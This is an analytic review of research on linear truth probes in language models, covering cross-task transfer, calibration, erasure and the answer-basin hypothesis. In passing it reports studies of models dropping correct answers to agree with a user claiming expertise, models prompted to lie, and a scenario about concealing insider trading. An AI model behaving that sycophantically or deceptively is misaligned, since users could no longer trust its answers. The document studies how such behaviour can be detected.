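In a transfer test, researchers train a probe on one dataset, test it on another, and compare it with a native probe, which is trained on the second dataset. Testing a probe on negated statements is one example. Suppose a probe trained on trivia has an AUC of 0.5 on arithmetic, where a native probe reaches 0.9. The activations for arithmetic then contain a truth signal, but the probe trained on trivia does not detect it. An AUC well below 0.5 would be a reversal like the one for negated statements.

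Researchers also compare the directions themselves, using the cosine:

cos(w_A, w_B) = (w_A · w_B) / (|w_A| |w_B|)

In 4,096 dimensions, two random directions almost always have a cosine within 0.05 of zero, so a cosine of 0.3 is a real overlap. Low cosines are harder to interpret, because errors in estimating the directions also push their cosine toward zero. If two probes each have a cosine of 0.5 with the same underlying direction, and their errors are unrelated, their cosine with each other is about 0.25.

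### When one probe can serve several tasks

A single linear direction can separate true from false statements across tasks even when the cosines between the tasks' own truth directions are low. Suppose true geography statements lie at (1, 0) and false ones at (−1, 0), while true sums lie at (0, 1) and false ones at (0, −1). The geography direction (1, 0) gives every sum a score of 0, so it doesn't separate true sums from false ones. But the direction (1, 1) gives every true item a score of 1 and every false item a score of −1. The same method works for any number of tasks whose mean differences are at right angles, because adding these differences gives a direction that has a positive dot product with each of them.

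The combined probe picks up noise from every direction it includes. If seven task directions were at right angles, with equally strong signals and equal noise in every direction, the combined probe would have an AUC of about 0.73 on tasks where the native probes reach 0.95.

If tasks have conflicting truth directions, no single linear probe works for all of them. For example, if true chemistry statements lie at (−1, 0) and false ones at (1, 0), and the direction from false to true is reversed for geography, any linear probe that ranks geography correctly ranks chemistry backward. Truth is then linear within each task but nonlinear overall, because the same score means different things in different tasks. Three tasks can also conflict if their truth directions are equally long vectors in a plane, each at 120° to the other two. These vectors add up to zero, so no direction has a positive dot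 product with all three.

### Evidence for many directions

*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2025) used seven question-answering datasets covering general knowledge, biology and arithmetic. Three models answered the questions, another language model marked the answers, and logistic probes learned to predict the marks from the answering models' activations. Probes transferred well among the general-knowledge datasets, but not to or from the biology and arithmetic datasets. Most pairs of probes had cosine similarities below 0.5, while the probes for TriviaQA and Natural Questions, two general-knowledge datasets with good transfer, had a cosine similarity above 0.7.

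They also trained sparse probes, with a penalty that sets most weights to zero. Most pairs of these probes shared less than 15% of their coordinates. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because when several coordinates carry similar information, small differences in the data can change which ones a sparse probe uses.

A stricter test replaced the probe for one task with a weighted sum of the other six probes, using the target task's own labels to fit the weights. This combined probe still did worse than the native probe, so the other six probes together miss part of what the native probe uses. A nonlinear network that routed each input among 16 small neural-network probes, trained on the six other tasks, only matched a linear probe trained on the same data.

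Yet a single linear probe trained on all seven tasks and the plain sum of seven separately trained probes were both only slightly worse than the native probes. Azizian and colleagues argue that the sum works because nearly orthogonal probes don't interfere with each other. But the sum would also work if the probes pointed in similar directions, because they would reinforce each other, so the result mainly shows that the directions don't conflict. One linear boundary works fairly well for all seven tasks, even though a boundary trained on six of them doesn't work for the seventh.

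These probes predicted whether the model's own answer was right, not whether a given statement was true. A probe could do this partly by detecting what makes a question hard, such as an obscure name in a trivia question or a large number in a sum. The probes' directions would then differ between tasks even if the model had a common truth signal.

Cho and colleagues supplied the answers themselves, which makes this explanation less likely, and transfer was still poor. Probes trained only on TruthfulQA had average AUCs between 0.39 and 0.66 on three other datasets, covering science exams, common sense and fact-checking. On HaluEval, where each item includes a passage as well as a question and an answer, they scored between 0.18 and 0.47, while a probe trained on HaluEval itself reached 0.99. The absolute cosine between the TruthfulQA and HaluEval directions was only 0.08. *Correctness Is a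 Direction* compared directions for TruthfulQA and two sets of exam questions in five models. No cosine exceeded 0.31, and most were within 0.17 of zero.

Transfer can fail even when the subject stays the same. Mishra and colleagues trained probes on one set of medical exam questions and changed one thing at a time. Moving to medical specialties missing from the training data lowered the AUC by 0.03 on average. Moving to a second medical exam lowered it by 0.12, and moving to a third lowered it by 0.21. Rewriting 100 questions from the third exam in the format of the first barely changed the AUC, from 0.561 to 0.559. Mishra and colleagues suspect that the drop comes from how the exam's wrong answers were written, though they reached this explanation by elimination and didn't test it. If they are right, the probe relied partly on how the wrong answers in its training set were written.

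### Layers and instructions

Directions also change between layers. Cho and colleagues compared probe weights across layers and found three phases, with boundaries at about 30% and 70% of the network's depth. The average similarity was 0.81 between layers in the last phase and 0.58 between layers in the middle phase. It was only 0.18 between layers in the first phase and later layers, so a direction from an early layer is a poor guide to the direction in a late one.

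*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* found that the best layer depends on the task. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, probes became accurate at much later layers for arithmetic than for simple facts about cities, and also for statements that require counting, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." A transfer test at one fixed layer may therefore compare a task that the model has finished processing with one that it hasn't.

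At layer 25 of 32, similarity in subject matter did not predict how well probes transferred between tasks. A probe trained on one-step sums such as "37 + 15 = 52" had an average AUC of 0.96 on statements about cities, including negations and conjunctions. But a probe trained on statements about which country two cities are in reached only 0.57 on the counting task with five cities, where a probe trained on the counting task itself reached 0.82. Both tasks use the same geographical knowledge, so the difference probably comes from the extra computation needed for counting. The counting statements are also longer, which could account for part of it.

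Instructions have a large effect on the geometry. The researchers compared bare statements with statements placed between the question "Is the following correct?" and the word "Answer:". For simple facts about cities, the directions with and without the question were almost at right angles, while directions from differently worded questions were very similar to each other. This may be because the probe detects the yes or no that the model is about to output after "Answer:". The change of final token from a period to a colon doesn't explain the result, because a question prompt that ended in a period gave similar results in the layers where truth directions appear.

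The instructions also improved some transfers. The average AUC of the one-step arithmetic probe on the three city tasks rose from 0.96 to 1.0 when both tasks included a question. Asking about correctness may therefore make the truth directions of different tasks more similar. It didn't help with the harder tasks, where the activations of true and false statements overlapped heavily even along the best direction.

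### Rewording and context

In all these tests, a low AUC may mean only that the probe points the wrong way. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* removes this possibility by training new probes for each kind of wording. The researchers added typos and stray punctuation to statements, rearranged them into the word order of the *Star Wars* character Yoda, and translated them into French and Spanish. They used perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, to measure how unfamiliar each version was. A perplexity of 20 means the model was, on average, as unsure of the next token as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely ones.

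Across ten models and four datasets, the separation between true and false statements generally weakened as perplexity rose. On simple statements in Llama 3.1 8B, the performance of linear and nonlinear probes declined at about the same rate, with slopes of −0.43 and −0.46, so the truth signal didn't just change into a form that only a nonlinear probe can detect. The model's own true-or-false judgments declined faster, with a slope of −0.64. The weaker separation could reflect either a graded signal or a threshold, as with facts that a model hasn't learned. Translation was an exception because it sharply reduced separation without making the text measurably less predictable.

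Changing the style of a statement harms probe performance less than these results might suggest. Mishra and colleagues rewrote textbook statements as patient questions, clinical notes and internet slang. The AUC of the probe trained on textbook statements fell by only 0.095 on average, although the notes and slang had six to seven times the perplexity of the original exam questions. Training on all four styles recovered about two-thirds of the loss.

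Text before a statement can also change the truth vector. *How Context Shapes Truth* measured this in four models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. Each prompt told the model to support or refute a statement, with or without relevant background text. For each statement, the researchers subtracted the activation for the false response from the activation for the true one. They measured the angle θ between the vectors with and without context, and the ratio r of their lengths.

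In early layers the two vectors were nearly at right angles. They moved closer together in the middle layers, around layer 15 in the two larger models, but never coincided. In later layers they stayed close for most datasets but separated again for some, especially when the context contradicted what the model had learned in training. In the final layer, r ranged from 0.85 to 1.34. For Llama 3.1 8B, r was 1.34 when the context agreed with the model's knowledge and still 1.20 when the context contradicted it.

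If a longer vector simply meant greater confidence, its length, r, should consistently track changes in the probabilities the model gives to "True" and "False". The researchers found such correlations in some combinations of model and dataset but not in others. This may be partly because the two activations for a statement come from prompts that ask for opposite responses, so their difference reflects the instruction to support or refute as well as truth. Averaging the vectors over equal numbers of true and false statements would cancel the instruction's effect, because a true response supports a true statement and refutes a false one. But the study calculated the angle and length for each statement before averaging, which leaves that effect in.

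### Shared directions that probes miss

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* that a probe that fails to transfer has missed a shared direction, and that researchers were wrong to conclude that no such direction exists. As with negation, a probe trained on one domain may learn a direction specific to that domain instead of the general one. They propose that models contain a spectrum of directions, some useful in every domain, some in several, and some in only one.

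The tests mainly used Llama 3.3 70B and covered five types of truth: definitions, facts about the world, logic, fiction and ethics. Probes transferred well among all five. The probes failed on two kinds of lying, with AUCs of about 0.55. In the first, the model abandoned its original answer to agree with a user who claimed to be an expert. In the second, the prompt asked the model to pretend to be dishonest, and the researchers labeled true statements as lies because those statements violated the user's expectation.

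A probe trained on all the domains together did well on every one, about as well as the best individual probes. This shows that one flat boundary can work for all of them, but not that the model has a single general truth signal. A sum of separate local directions would also work, as in the example of geography and arithmetic, and Ying and colleagues mention this possibility. The shared direction also can't represent truth, because the labels for the second kind of lying are the reverse of truth. It may be closer to representing whether a response meets the expectations set by the conversation.

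The low cosines need another look too. The HaluEval result is odd, because directions at right angles suggest an AUC near 0.5, not one as low as 0.18. Ying and colleagues explain why the ordinary cosine misleads. Suppose the first coordinate of the activations has a standard deviation of 10 and the second one of 0.1. The probes (1, 1) and (1, −1) have a cosine of 0, but their scores are almost identical because the second coordinate hardly varies. They therefore weight the cosine by Σ, the covariance of the test data:

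cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_AᵀΣw_B / √((w_AᵀΣw_A)(w_BᵀΣw_B))

The weighted cosine between the two example probes is 0.9998. Across pairs of datasets in Llama 3.3 70B, the weighted cosine explained 98% of the variance in transfer AUC, while the ordinary cosine explained 56%. Probes for definitions and facts transferred with an AUC of 0.99, even though the ordinary cosine between them was close to zero.

The 98% is less surprising once the weighted cosine is written out. If w_B is the covariance-corrected mean difference, then Σw_B is proportional to the plain mean difference between true and false items in dataset B. The numerator of the weighted cosine therefore measures how far apart probe A places those two groups, and the denominator includes the spread of probe A's scores. AUC depends mostly on the same two quantities, so the weighted cosine nearly restates the transfer result. It does show,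 however, that near-zero ordinary cosines are poor evidence for separate truth directions.

Erasure provides more direct evidence. Using a procedure called Stratified INLP, Ying and colleagues trained a probe on all domains, projected its direction out of the activations, and repeated the process on what remained. The first five directions were all accurate across domains, and the accuracy of the first ranged from 0.85 on logic to 1.00 on a scenario about lying to conceal insider trading. The researchers then removed these directions and those shared by smaller groups of domains, and trained probes on one domain at a time. Most of these probes were accurate on their own domain and near chance on the others.

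If the model had only local directions at right angles, with equal signals and equal noise, the procedure should find one shared direction. With two domains and mean differences v₁ and v₂, projecting out v₁ + v₂ leaves (v₁ − v₂)/2 for one domain and −(v₁ − v₂)/2 for the other. Finding five directions is therefore some evidence of a shared signal, but it isn't conclusive, because noise in real activations is unequal and a logistic probe's direction usually differs from the mean difference. Projecting out the probe's direction then leaves part of the same signal behind, and another probe can still be trained on it, so five directions don't imply five separate truth signals.

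The second erasure experiment used LEACE, a method that removes everything a linear probe could use to predict the labels in one domain. Probes for the erased domain fell to chance, but new probes for the other domains were still almost perfect on their own data. The domains therefore don't all share a single direction, since erasing it for fiction would also have erased it for logic. Transfer between the remaining domains sometimes survived and sometimes failed completely, depending on which domain the researchers had erased. This is consistent with groups of domains sharing some directions.

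Training a base model to be an assistant can change how well truth probes transfer between tasks. In the base versions of Llama 70B and 8B, probes trained on ordinary truth had an AUC of 0.74 on answers given to please the user. In the chat versions, this fell to 0.62 for the 70B model and 0.59 for the 8B model. Qwen models showed the same change only when the probes were trained with a stronger penalty on large weights, so the size of the change depends partly on how the probe is trained.

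The best evidence for a shared signal comes from training a probe on several datasets together and testing it on one left out of training. If the new dataset's mean difference were orthogonal to those of the training datasets, a probe built from the training differences would score about 0.5. Cho and colleagues ran this test on the three datasets where TruthfulQA probes had done badly.

| Model | TruthfulQA probe on TruthfulQA | TruthfulQA probe on other datasets | Joint probe on a dataset left out of training |
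|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.732 | 0.500 | 0.503 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.924 | 0.621 | 0.729 |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 0.877 | 0.532 | 0.848 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.970 | 0.648 | 0.799 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.901 | 0.660 | 0.905 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.930 | 0.394 | 0.806 |

Joint training helped every model with at least a billion parameters and hardly helped GPT-2. The difference may be due to instruction tuning rather than size, because all the larger models in the comparison had instruction tuning and the GPT-2 models did not. Azizian and colleagues did not have similar success when they held out one of their seven tasks. They used the model's own answers, and a signal for whether a given answer is correct may be more consistent across datasets than a signal for whether the model will answer a question correctly. The shared signal might also be something simpler than truth, such as how well an answer fits its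 question.

### Comparing scores across tasks

Even a shared direction doesn't make scores comparable. Suppose truth is graded in log-odds ℓ within each dataset. Apart from noise, the score of a statement in dataset t is

s = a_t + b_t ℓ

where a_t is the probe's score at even odds and b_t is how far the score moves for each unit of log-odds. Turning the truth vector away from the probe by an angle θ and multiplying its length by r changes b_t by a factor of r cos θ. The table shows what a score of 2 would mean in four datasets.

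| Dataset | a_t | b_t | Log-odds behind a score of 2 | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0.88 |
| Truth vector turned by 60° | 0 | 0.5 | 4 | 0.98 |
| Truth vector twice as long | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0.73 |
| All activations shifted along the probe | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.62 |

Without noise, the probe would rank statements perfectly by confidence within each dataset. AUC within a dataset doesn't depend on a_t, because adding the same amount to every score leaves the ranking unchanged. A probe can therefore transfer well by AUC even if the same score corresponds to different levels of confidence in different datasets.

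Cut-offs vary a great deal in practice. When Azizian and colleagues applied probes with their default cut-off to a task left out of training, the probes accepted 34% of wrong answers on average, and at least 69% in the worst fifth of cases. Choosing the cut-off with a method designed for several tasks reduced the average to 9%, but it also reduced the share of right answers accepted from 52% to 24%. In one model that Mishra and colleagues studied, the best cut-off on the probe's probability scale ranged from 0.04 to 1.00 depending on writing style.

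Mishra and colleagues also found that the probes' probabilities differed from the actual share of correct statements by 0.34 on average. Rescaling the scores with a fitted logistic curve reduced this difference to 0.135. The probes were badly calibrated on textbook prose too, so changes of style can't be the only cause. With over 2,000 weights and only about 800 training statements, the probes could fit almost any set of labels perfectly, and such probes tend to produce extreme scores on new data.

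These results compare scores with truth, and a score could predict truth poorly while still tracking the model's confidence. If a model is overconfident on one exam but not on another, even a probe that measured its confidence perfectly would need a different cut-off for each. The unstable cut-offs are therefore a good reason not to treat a score of 2 as the same probability of being correct everywhere, but they are weaker evidence that the score corresponds to different levels of confidence.

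Pooling datasets with different scales can make a threshold signal look graded, as can mixing familiar and invented statements. If the probe captures less of the signal on harder tasks, where the model's confidence is also lower, the pooled scores will correlate with confidence even though the signal takes only two values within each dataset.

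## Measurements of probe scores against the model's confidence

To find out whether a probe score tracks a model's confidence, researchers need a measure of confidence that doesn't come from the probe. They use several measures, which can differ widely on the same question. Suppose a model answers "What is the capital of Australia?" 20 times, drawing each token at random from its predicted probabilities, and gives "Sydney" 12 times and "Canberra" 8 times. The last two values in the table are invented because they can't be calculated from the 20 answers.

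| Measure | Value | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 0.49 | Count the pairs of samples that give the same answer |
| Share of right samples | 0.40 | Compare the samples with the correct answer |
| Token probability of "Sydney" | About 0.60 | Read it from the output |
| Self-evaluation of "Sydney" | 0.75 | Show the model the answer and read the probability of "true" against "false" |
| Stated confidence | 0.90 | Ask the model for a number |

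The share of correct samples measures a model's competence on a question more than its confidence in an answer, since a model that wrongly answered "Sydney" every time would have perfect agreement and no correct samples. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) uses this share, out of 20 samples, to estimate how reliably a model retrieves a fact, and treats token probability and stated confidence as separate predictors. Researchers use the actual frequency of correct answers, calculated over many answers, to check whether the other measures are calibrated.

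These measures can also respond differently to the same change. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, sampled forecasts from an 8-billion-parameter model at increasing temperatures, which makes the choice of tokens more random. The share of samples that gave a question's most common answer fell from 66% to 30%, while accuracy stayed near 37% and stated confidence near 50%. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, tracked several measures over conversations in which a user replied to a model's answer. In Qwen2.5-7B, stated confidence fell as the conversation went on, even when accuracy was flat or rising, while the probability of the answer's tokens often rose. The self-evaluation score hardly changed, except when the user talked the model out of a correct answer, in which case it fell by 0.85 on average. Because these measures can move in opposite directions,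 a probe score can't track all of them at once.

### A probe trained to predict accuracy

In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) found the closest match between a probe score and a graded measure. They had three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters answer each question 50 times and recorded the share of correct answers. They then trained a probe to predict this share from the activation at the end of the prompt, using ridge regression (linear regression with a penalty on large weights). They prompted the models only for an answer, without mentioning confidence.

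In the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, position along the probe's direction had a correlation of 0.80 with binned accuracy. The average scores for right and wrong answers were 1.88 standard deviations apart, which corresponds to an AUC of about 0.91 if both groups' scores are normally distributed. On test questions, the probe explained up to 55% of the variance in accuracy.

This is good evidence that the activations contain information about how likely the model is to succeed, but it doesn't show that the model stores this as a graded quantity. A probe trained on a graded target will produce graded scores if any information in the activations allows it. Suppose the share of right answers is 0.1, plus 0.16 for each of five yes-or-no properties of the problem, such as being short or containing no fractions. If the model represents each property as either present or absent, a linear probe can add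 up the five values and predict accuracy perfectly, on a scale with six levels from 0.1 to 0.9. Testing on new questions doesn't rule this out, because the same properties predict accuracy there too. The experiment also used activations from before the model wrote an answer, so the probe could only use what the model had computed about the question.

Miao and Ungar trained a second ridge probe to predict the confidence the model states when asked to rate its chances without solving the problem. This probe explained up to 85% of the variance in stated confidence, and its direction had a cosine similarity below 0.04 with the accuracy probe's direction in every layer. They conclude that the model encodes its chance of success but does not use it when stating its confidence.

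The conclusion is plausible, since stated confidence was badly calibrated. But the cosine is weak evidence for it, because the cosine ignores how much the activations vary in each direction. The covariance-weighted cosine from the previous section would be more informative, since for two probes on the same activations it equals the correlation between their scores. Miao and Ungar also compared ten-dimensional subspaces and found average angles of 76° to 80°, about the same as for random subspaces, but these angles ignore this variation too.

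The result also depends on how one computes the directions. With mean differences between high and low values instead of ridge weights, the cosine between the confidence and accuracy directions reached +0.26 when the model only rated itself, but fell as low as −0.63 when the prompt asked for both a rating and a solution. Miao and Ungar call this "reasoning contamination" and attribute it to solving the problem. However, their prompt asks for the rating first, and they read the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model has written any reasoning, so the reversal may come from the wording of the request.

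### Calibrated probabilities

Other studies test whether a probe's probabilities are calibrated. The usual measure is expected calibration error, which sorts the predictions into bins by confidence and averages the mismatch:

ECE = Σ (n_b/N) · |acc(b) − conf(b)|

Here n_b is the number of predictions in bin b, N is the total number of predictions, acc(b) is the share of correct answers in the bin, and conf(b) is the average confidence in the bin. If a model is right 70% of the time on answers with 0.90 confidence, and 50% of the time on an equal number with 0.50 confidence, its calibration error is 0.10.

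*Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) was an early comparison that examined why probes often answer questions better than the models they read. One suggestion at the time was that models "lie", meaning that they give high probability to statements they represent as false. Liu and colleagues trained linear probes on GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, two older open models, and compared them with the models' output probabilities on three sets of questions. The probes were more accurate and much better calibrated. Most disagreements occurred where the probe or the output had low confidence. Cases where both were confident but disagreed were common only in CREAK, a set of factual claims on which the probes also made many errors.

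Averaging the probe's probabilities with the model's output probabilities was sometimes more accurate than using either alone. On science questions, GPT-J's output was right 84.1% of the time, the probe 88.6% and the mixture 90.5%, so each contained information that the other lacked. Liu and colleagues concluded that the model must encode some of the information nonlinearly. A simpler explanation is that the probe read the activation after the answer, while the output probabilities come from activations before it. In those earlier activations, the log-odds between two one-token answers are linear by construction.

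The probes also had an advantage over the model's outputs because they were trained on labeled answers. After Liu and colleagues trained GPT-2 XL itself on correct answers, its output scored 6.9 percentage points higher than the probe on the science questions, 4.0 points higher on CREAK, and 1.7 points lower on the third set.

The same imbalance affects the forecasting study by Sarfati and colleagues. Their main model, Eternis-Forecaster 8B, answers questions about future events from news articles and gives a probability that its answer is right. The probe learned to predict from the activations whether each forecast would be correct. On 3,020 test forecasts, the probe's calibration error was 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the model's stated confidence. Stated confidence was fairly accurate below 0.5 but too high above it. Forecasts that the model rated at 0.93 came true 70% of the time,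 and those it rated at 0.75 only 44%.

However, the probe did not rank the forecasts any better than stated confidence did (AUC 0.756 versus 0.758). The two therefore differ mainly in scale, and anyone with a few hundred resolved forecasts could correct much of the difference by relabeling a stated confidence of 0.93 as 0.70 and one of 0.75 as 0.44. Sarfati and colleagues did rescale stated confidence in a test on competition mathematics, using a model trained to state calibrated confidence. The calibration error of the rescaled confidence was 0.125, slightly lower than the probe's 0.143, although the probe still ranked the answers better.

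The forecasting result is also weak evidence about position along a direction, because the probe was not linear in the activations. It projected the activation at each token onto two sets of directions, multiplied the projections together, and averaged the products over the tokens. Other probes, which took a weighted average of the activations, were about as good at ranking forecasts but were persistently overconfident. Results from GLM-4.7-Flash, another model in the study, are better evidence for a linear readout. A linear probe on its average activation had a calibration error of 0.054 without rescaling, compared with 0.287 for stated confidence.

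Even a well-calibrated linear probe may be reading a coarse signal. Suppose a switch gives a score of +1 to one group of statements, 80% of which are true, and −1 to another group, 30% of which are true. The logistic curve σ(1.12s + 0.27) converts these scores into 0.80 and 0.30, so the calibration error is zero even though the probe outputs only two probabilities. With added noise, the calibrated probabilities would also vary smoothly, as in the earlier example of a noisy threshold. Logistic regression fits such a curve during training, so the problem arises even without later rescaling.

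Several studies do rescale probe scores. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* trained probes on simple factual statements in Llama 3.1 8B and tested them on exam and trivia questions. The best-calibrated probe was a linear support vector machine, which doesn't produce probabilities, so the researchers fitted a logistic curve to its scores. With a cut-off of 0.5, it accepted 80% of the model's trivia answers. Of the accepted answers, 64% were right, compared with 55% of all the answers, so the probe helped but the cut-off was too lenient.

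In their final experiment, Miao and Ungar rescaled the accuracy probe's predictions with isotonic regression, which can fit any curve that never decreases, and then steered the model's stated confidence toward the rescaled values. On mathematics problems, the calibration error of stated confidence fell from 0.149 to 0.037 in Llama, from 0.351 to 0.033 in Mistral and from 0.360 to 0.107 in Qwen. The method is useful for correcting the confidence a model states to its users, but it would work equally well if the accuracy probe were summing several on/off features.

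### Answer probability in place of truth

A probe score may also track the model's confidence closely without representing truth. In *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) claim that the directions researchers find for correctness, safety and social bias order answers by how likely the model is to give them. These directions would appear to represent truth only because a model's most likely answer is usually correct.

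A model can reach one answer through many different texts, such as several solutions to a mathematics problem. Yu and colleagues call the set of all continuations that give answer a its basin, and their total probability its mass, m(a). They measure how concentrated the answers are with

C₂ = Σ m(a)²,

which is the probability that two independent samples agree. If "Sydney" has a mass of 0.6 and "Canberra" 0.4, C₂ is 0.52, and the agreement of 0.49 in the opening table is an estimate of it from 20 samples.

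The hypothesis concerns two directions that are the same for every question. Before the model answers, position along w_Q should rise with C₂. After it has answered, position along w_A should rise with the mass of the answer given. For any two answers a and b to the same question, the average activations h̄(a) and h̄(b) should satisfy

log(m(a)/m(b)) · w_A · (h̄(a) − h̄(b)) > 0,

so the likelier answer always has the higher score. For multiple-choice questions, Yu and colleagues measure mass with the logits of the option letters, averaged over different orders of the options to cancel any preference for a particular position.

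They tested the hypothesis on two Qwen2.5 and two Gemma 3 base models, with 4 to 14 billion parameters. They trained probes on 500 questions to predict concentration before the answer. The rank correlations between predicted and actual concentration were 0.68 to 0.75 on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, and 0.38 to 0.68 on multiple-choice questions about social bias and safety. These probes had a graded target, like Miao and Ungar's, so their scores could come from a sum of simpler features.

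Yu and colleagues trained probes on pairs of incorrect answers to the same question, with the more likely answer as the positive example, so the labels contained no information about which answers were true. On new questions from ARC-Challenge, a science exam with four options per question, the researchers selected the answer with the highest probe score and counted how often it was right.

| Model | Highest token probability | Probe trained on pairs with a large gap in mass | Probe trained on wrong answers only |
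|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 50.0% | 79.4% | 78.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 56.4% | 82.1% | 81.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 55.6% | 73.0% | 69.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 65.4% | 86.6% | 83.3% |

The first column gives the results of choosing the answer whose wording has the highest average log-probability per token. This is a weaker measure than the answer's probability mass, so the probes' lead over it doesn't show that they are more accurate than the model's own choice of letter.

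A direction that ranks wrong answers by mass also picks out right ones, as the hypothesis predicts, but another explanation fits this result about equally well. Some wrong answers are more plausible than others, and a model that represents their plausibility would also tend to give the more plausible ones more often. A probe trained on wrong answers could then learn a direction for "true according to the model", a quantity that is nearly the same as the answer's mass on an ordinary exam.

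The probes' rankings also don't show whether the signal is graded. On ARC-Challenge, probes trained on pairs with a large gap in mass ordered 80% to 83% of all pairs of options correctly. A signal with only two values could do as well. Four options make six pairs, and a signal that separated the two most likely options from the other two would order four of them correctly. Ordering the remaining two pairs at random would bring the average to 83%.

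### Reversing the labels and the effect of steering

To separate correctness from probability mass, Yu and colleagues trained probes on two sets of answer pairs. The right answer was much likelier than the wrong one in the first set and much less likely in the second, but it was the positive example in both. On the same new questions, probes trained on the first set beat the token-probability baseline in all twelve combinations of model and dataset, while probes trained on the second fell below it in all twelve.

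If a probe learned correctness, the choice of training questions should matter less. But the second condition consists of questions the model confidently gets wrong, where it may not represent the right answer as true. A probe for what the model represents as true would also fail with these labels. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against a direction for truth in the world than against one for what the model represents as true.

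The mathematics results fit the hypothesis less well. Yu and colleagues sampled 128 written solutions per problem from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. In the conflicting training data, the right answer appeared in about 26 of the 128 solutions and the wrong one in about 102. A probe that learned from these examples to favor unlikely answers should do badly whenever the common answer is right. Yet the probe trained on them picked a correct solution for 70.7% of 188 new problems, compared with 78.7% for the probe trained on pairs where the right answer was more likely. It must have learned something about correctness, or about the features of a sound solution, that does not depend on how probable the model finds the answer.

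In a steering experiment on Gemma 3 4B, Yu and colleagues computed a vector by averaging the activations of right answers minus those of wrong answers, using questions on which the model gave the right answer a higher probability. They then added small multiples of the same vector while the model scored the options for new questions. On both the social-bias and the safety questions, the answer that was more likely before steering gained more log-probability than the other, whether it was right or wrong.

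A vector that added a fixed amount of support to true answers would have helped the right answer in both cases. The observed pattern looks more like sharpening, in which steering strengthens whatever preference the model already had. For example, if steering multiplied the log-odds between two answers by 1.1, log-odds of +2 in favor of the right answer would become +2.2, and log-odds of −2 would become −2.2. The effect appeared in one small base model, and the source questions never separated correctness from mass, so a vector from other data might behave differently. Still, the result shows that a vector built from correct-minus-wrong differences can make a model more confident in its mistakes.

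### Common misconceptions

Misconceptions should help separate truth from answer probability, because a model may give high probability to false claims that many people repeat. Cho and colleagues compared probes with several output-based measures in four models on TruthfulQA. Self-evaluation had AUCs of 0.44 to 0.64, and semantic entropy, which measures how much sampled answers differ in meaning, had AUCs of 0.55 to 0.60. The probes reached 0.80 to 0.94. The probes lost this advantage on three ordinary question sets. In Qwen2 7B, self-evaluation scored 0.93 to 0.95 on those sets, and a probe based on class averages scored 0.91 to 0.97.

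The gap is also large when choosing among several answers. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, selecting the TruthfulQA answer with the highest log-probability was correct 29% to 40% of the time across five models. Selecting answers with a mean-difference direction computed from fifty labeled examples was correct 72% to 81% of the time.

The probes must use something that these output measures don't capture, even if they learned to give likely answers low scores. A defender of the answer-basin account could point out that they trained on TruthfulQA, where popular answers are often wrong. They may therefore have learned to score likely answers low, like the probes that Yu and colleagues trained on confident mistakes. But reversing the output measures' ranking raises an AUC of 0.44 to only 0.56, far below 0.80. The probes might be using truth, or a feature of how TruthfulQA's wrong answers were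 written, which earlier controls did not rule out.

A cleaner test would train a probe on ordinary facts, where truth and answer probability agree, and apply it to misconceptions, where they conflict. *Correctness Is a Direction* comes close to this. Directions from ARC-Challenge improved accuracy on other exam questions by 6 to 20 percentage points but failed to transfer to TruthfulQA. The answer-basin account predicts this failure, but so does the study's own explanation that the two datasets have separate correctness directions. Deciding between them would require measuring the mass of each TruthfulQA answer and checking whether the transferred scores follow it.

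### Scores within one class

All of this suggests a stricter test of whether the size of a truth signal tracks confidence:

1. Train a probe on statements labeled only true or false, so that nothing in its training rewards graded scores.
2. Measure the model's confidence in new statements with a separate prompt, and convert it to log-odds.
3. Divide the new statements by whether they are true, and by whether the model rates them above or below even odds.
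4. Within each of the four groups, check whether the score rises with the log-odds.

The example in the first section compared scores only among true statements, which was enough because its model was never wrong. A real model gives some true statements less than even odds, and a threshold signal that depends on which side of even odds the model falls will give those statements a negative score. With a calibrated model and the example's eight confidence levels, such a signal has a correlation of 0.62 with log-odds among true statements. The signal is constant among true statements that the model rates above even odds.

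The test should also use one kind of statement at a time because middle scores are ambiguous, as Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad pointed out. It should avoid late activations in prompts that ask for a verdict, where a probe might only pick up the log-odds of the coming output.

No study discussed here runs the whole test, but several run part of it. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* trained probes on true-or-false labels alone but compared their scores with correctness, not with the model's confidence. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, looked only at statements that a probe had classified as true, across 12 models. They combined each statement P with other statements x that the model did not reject, in the form "Given x, P", and counted how often the probe's probability for "true" stayed above a threshold. Statements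 that the probe gave a higher probability on their own were more stable, and this probability explained 39% to 47% of the variation in stability for the median model.

This is weaker evidence than it seems that the size of the score carries information among accepted statements. The threshold was the lowest probability of any accepted statement, so a statement that started just above it needed only a small disturbance to fall below. A binary score with some noise would produce some of the same pattern. A more independent check compared statements with similar probabilities after a user had repeatedly challenged the model about them. The less stable statements moved more in 83% of the combinations of model and subject, so the probability alone doesn't capture how easily a model's answer changes.

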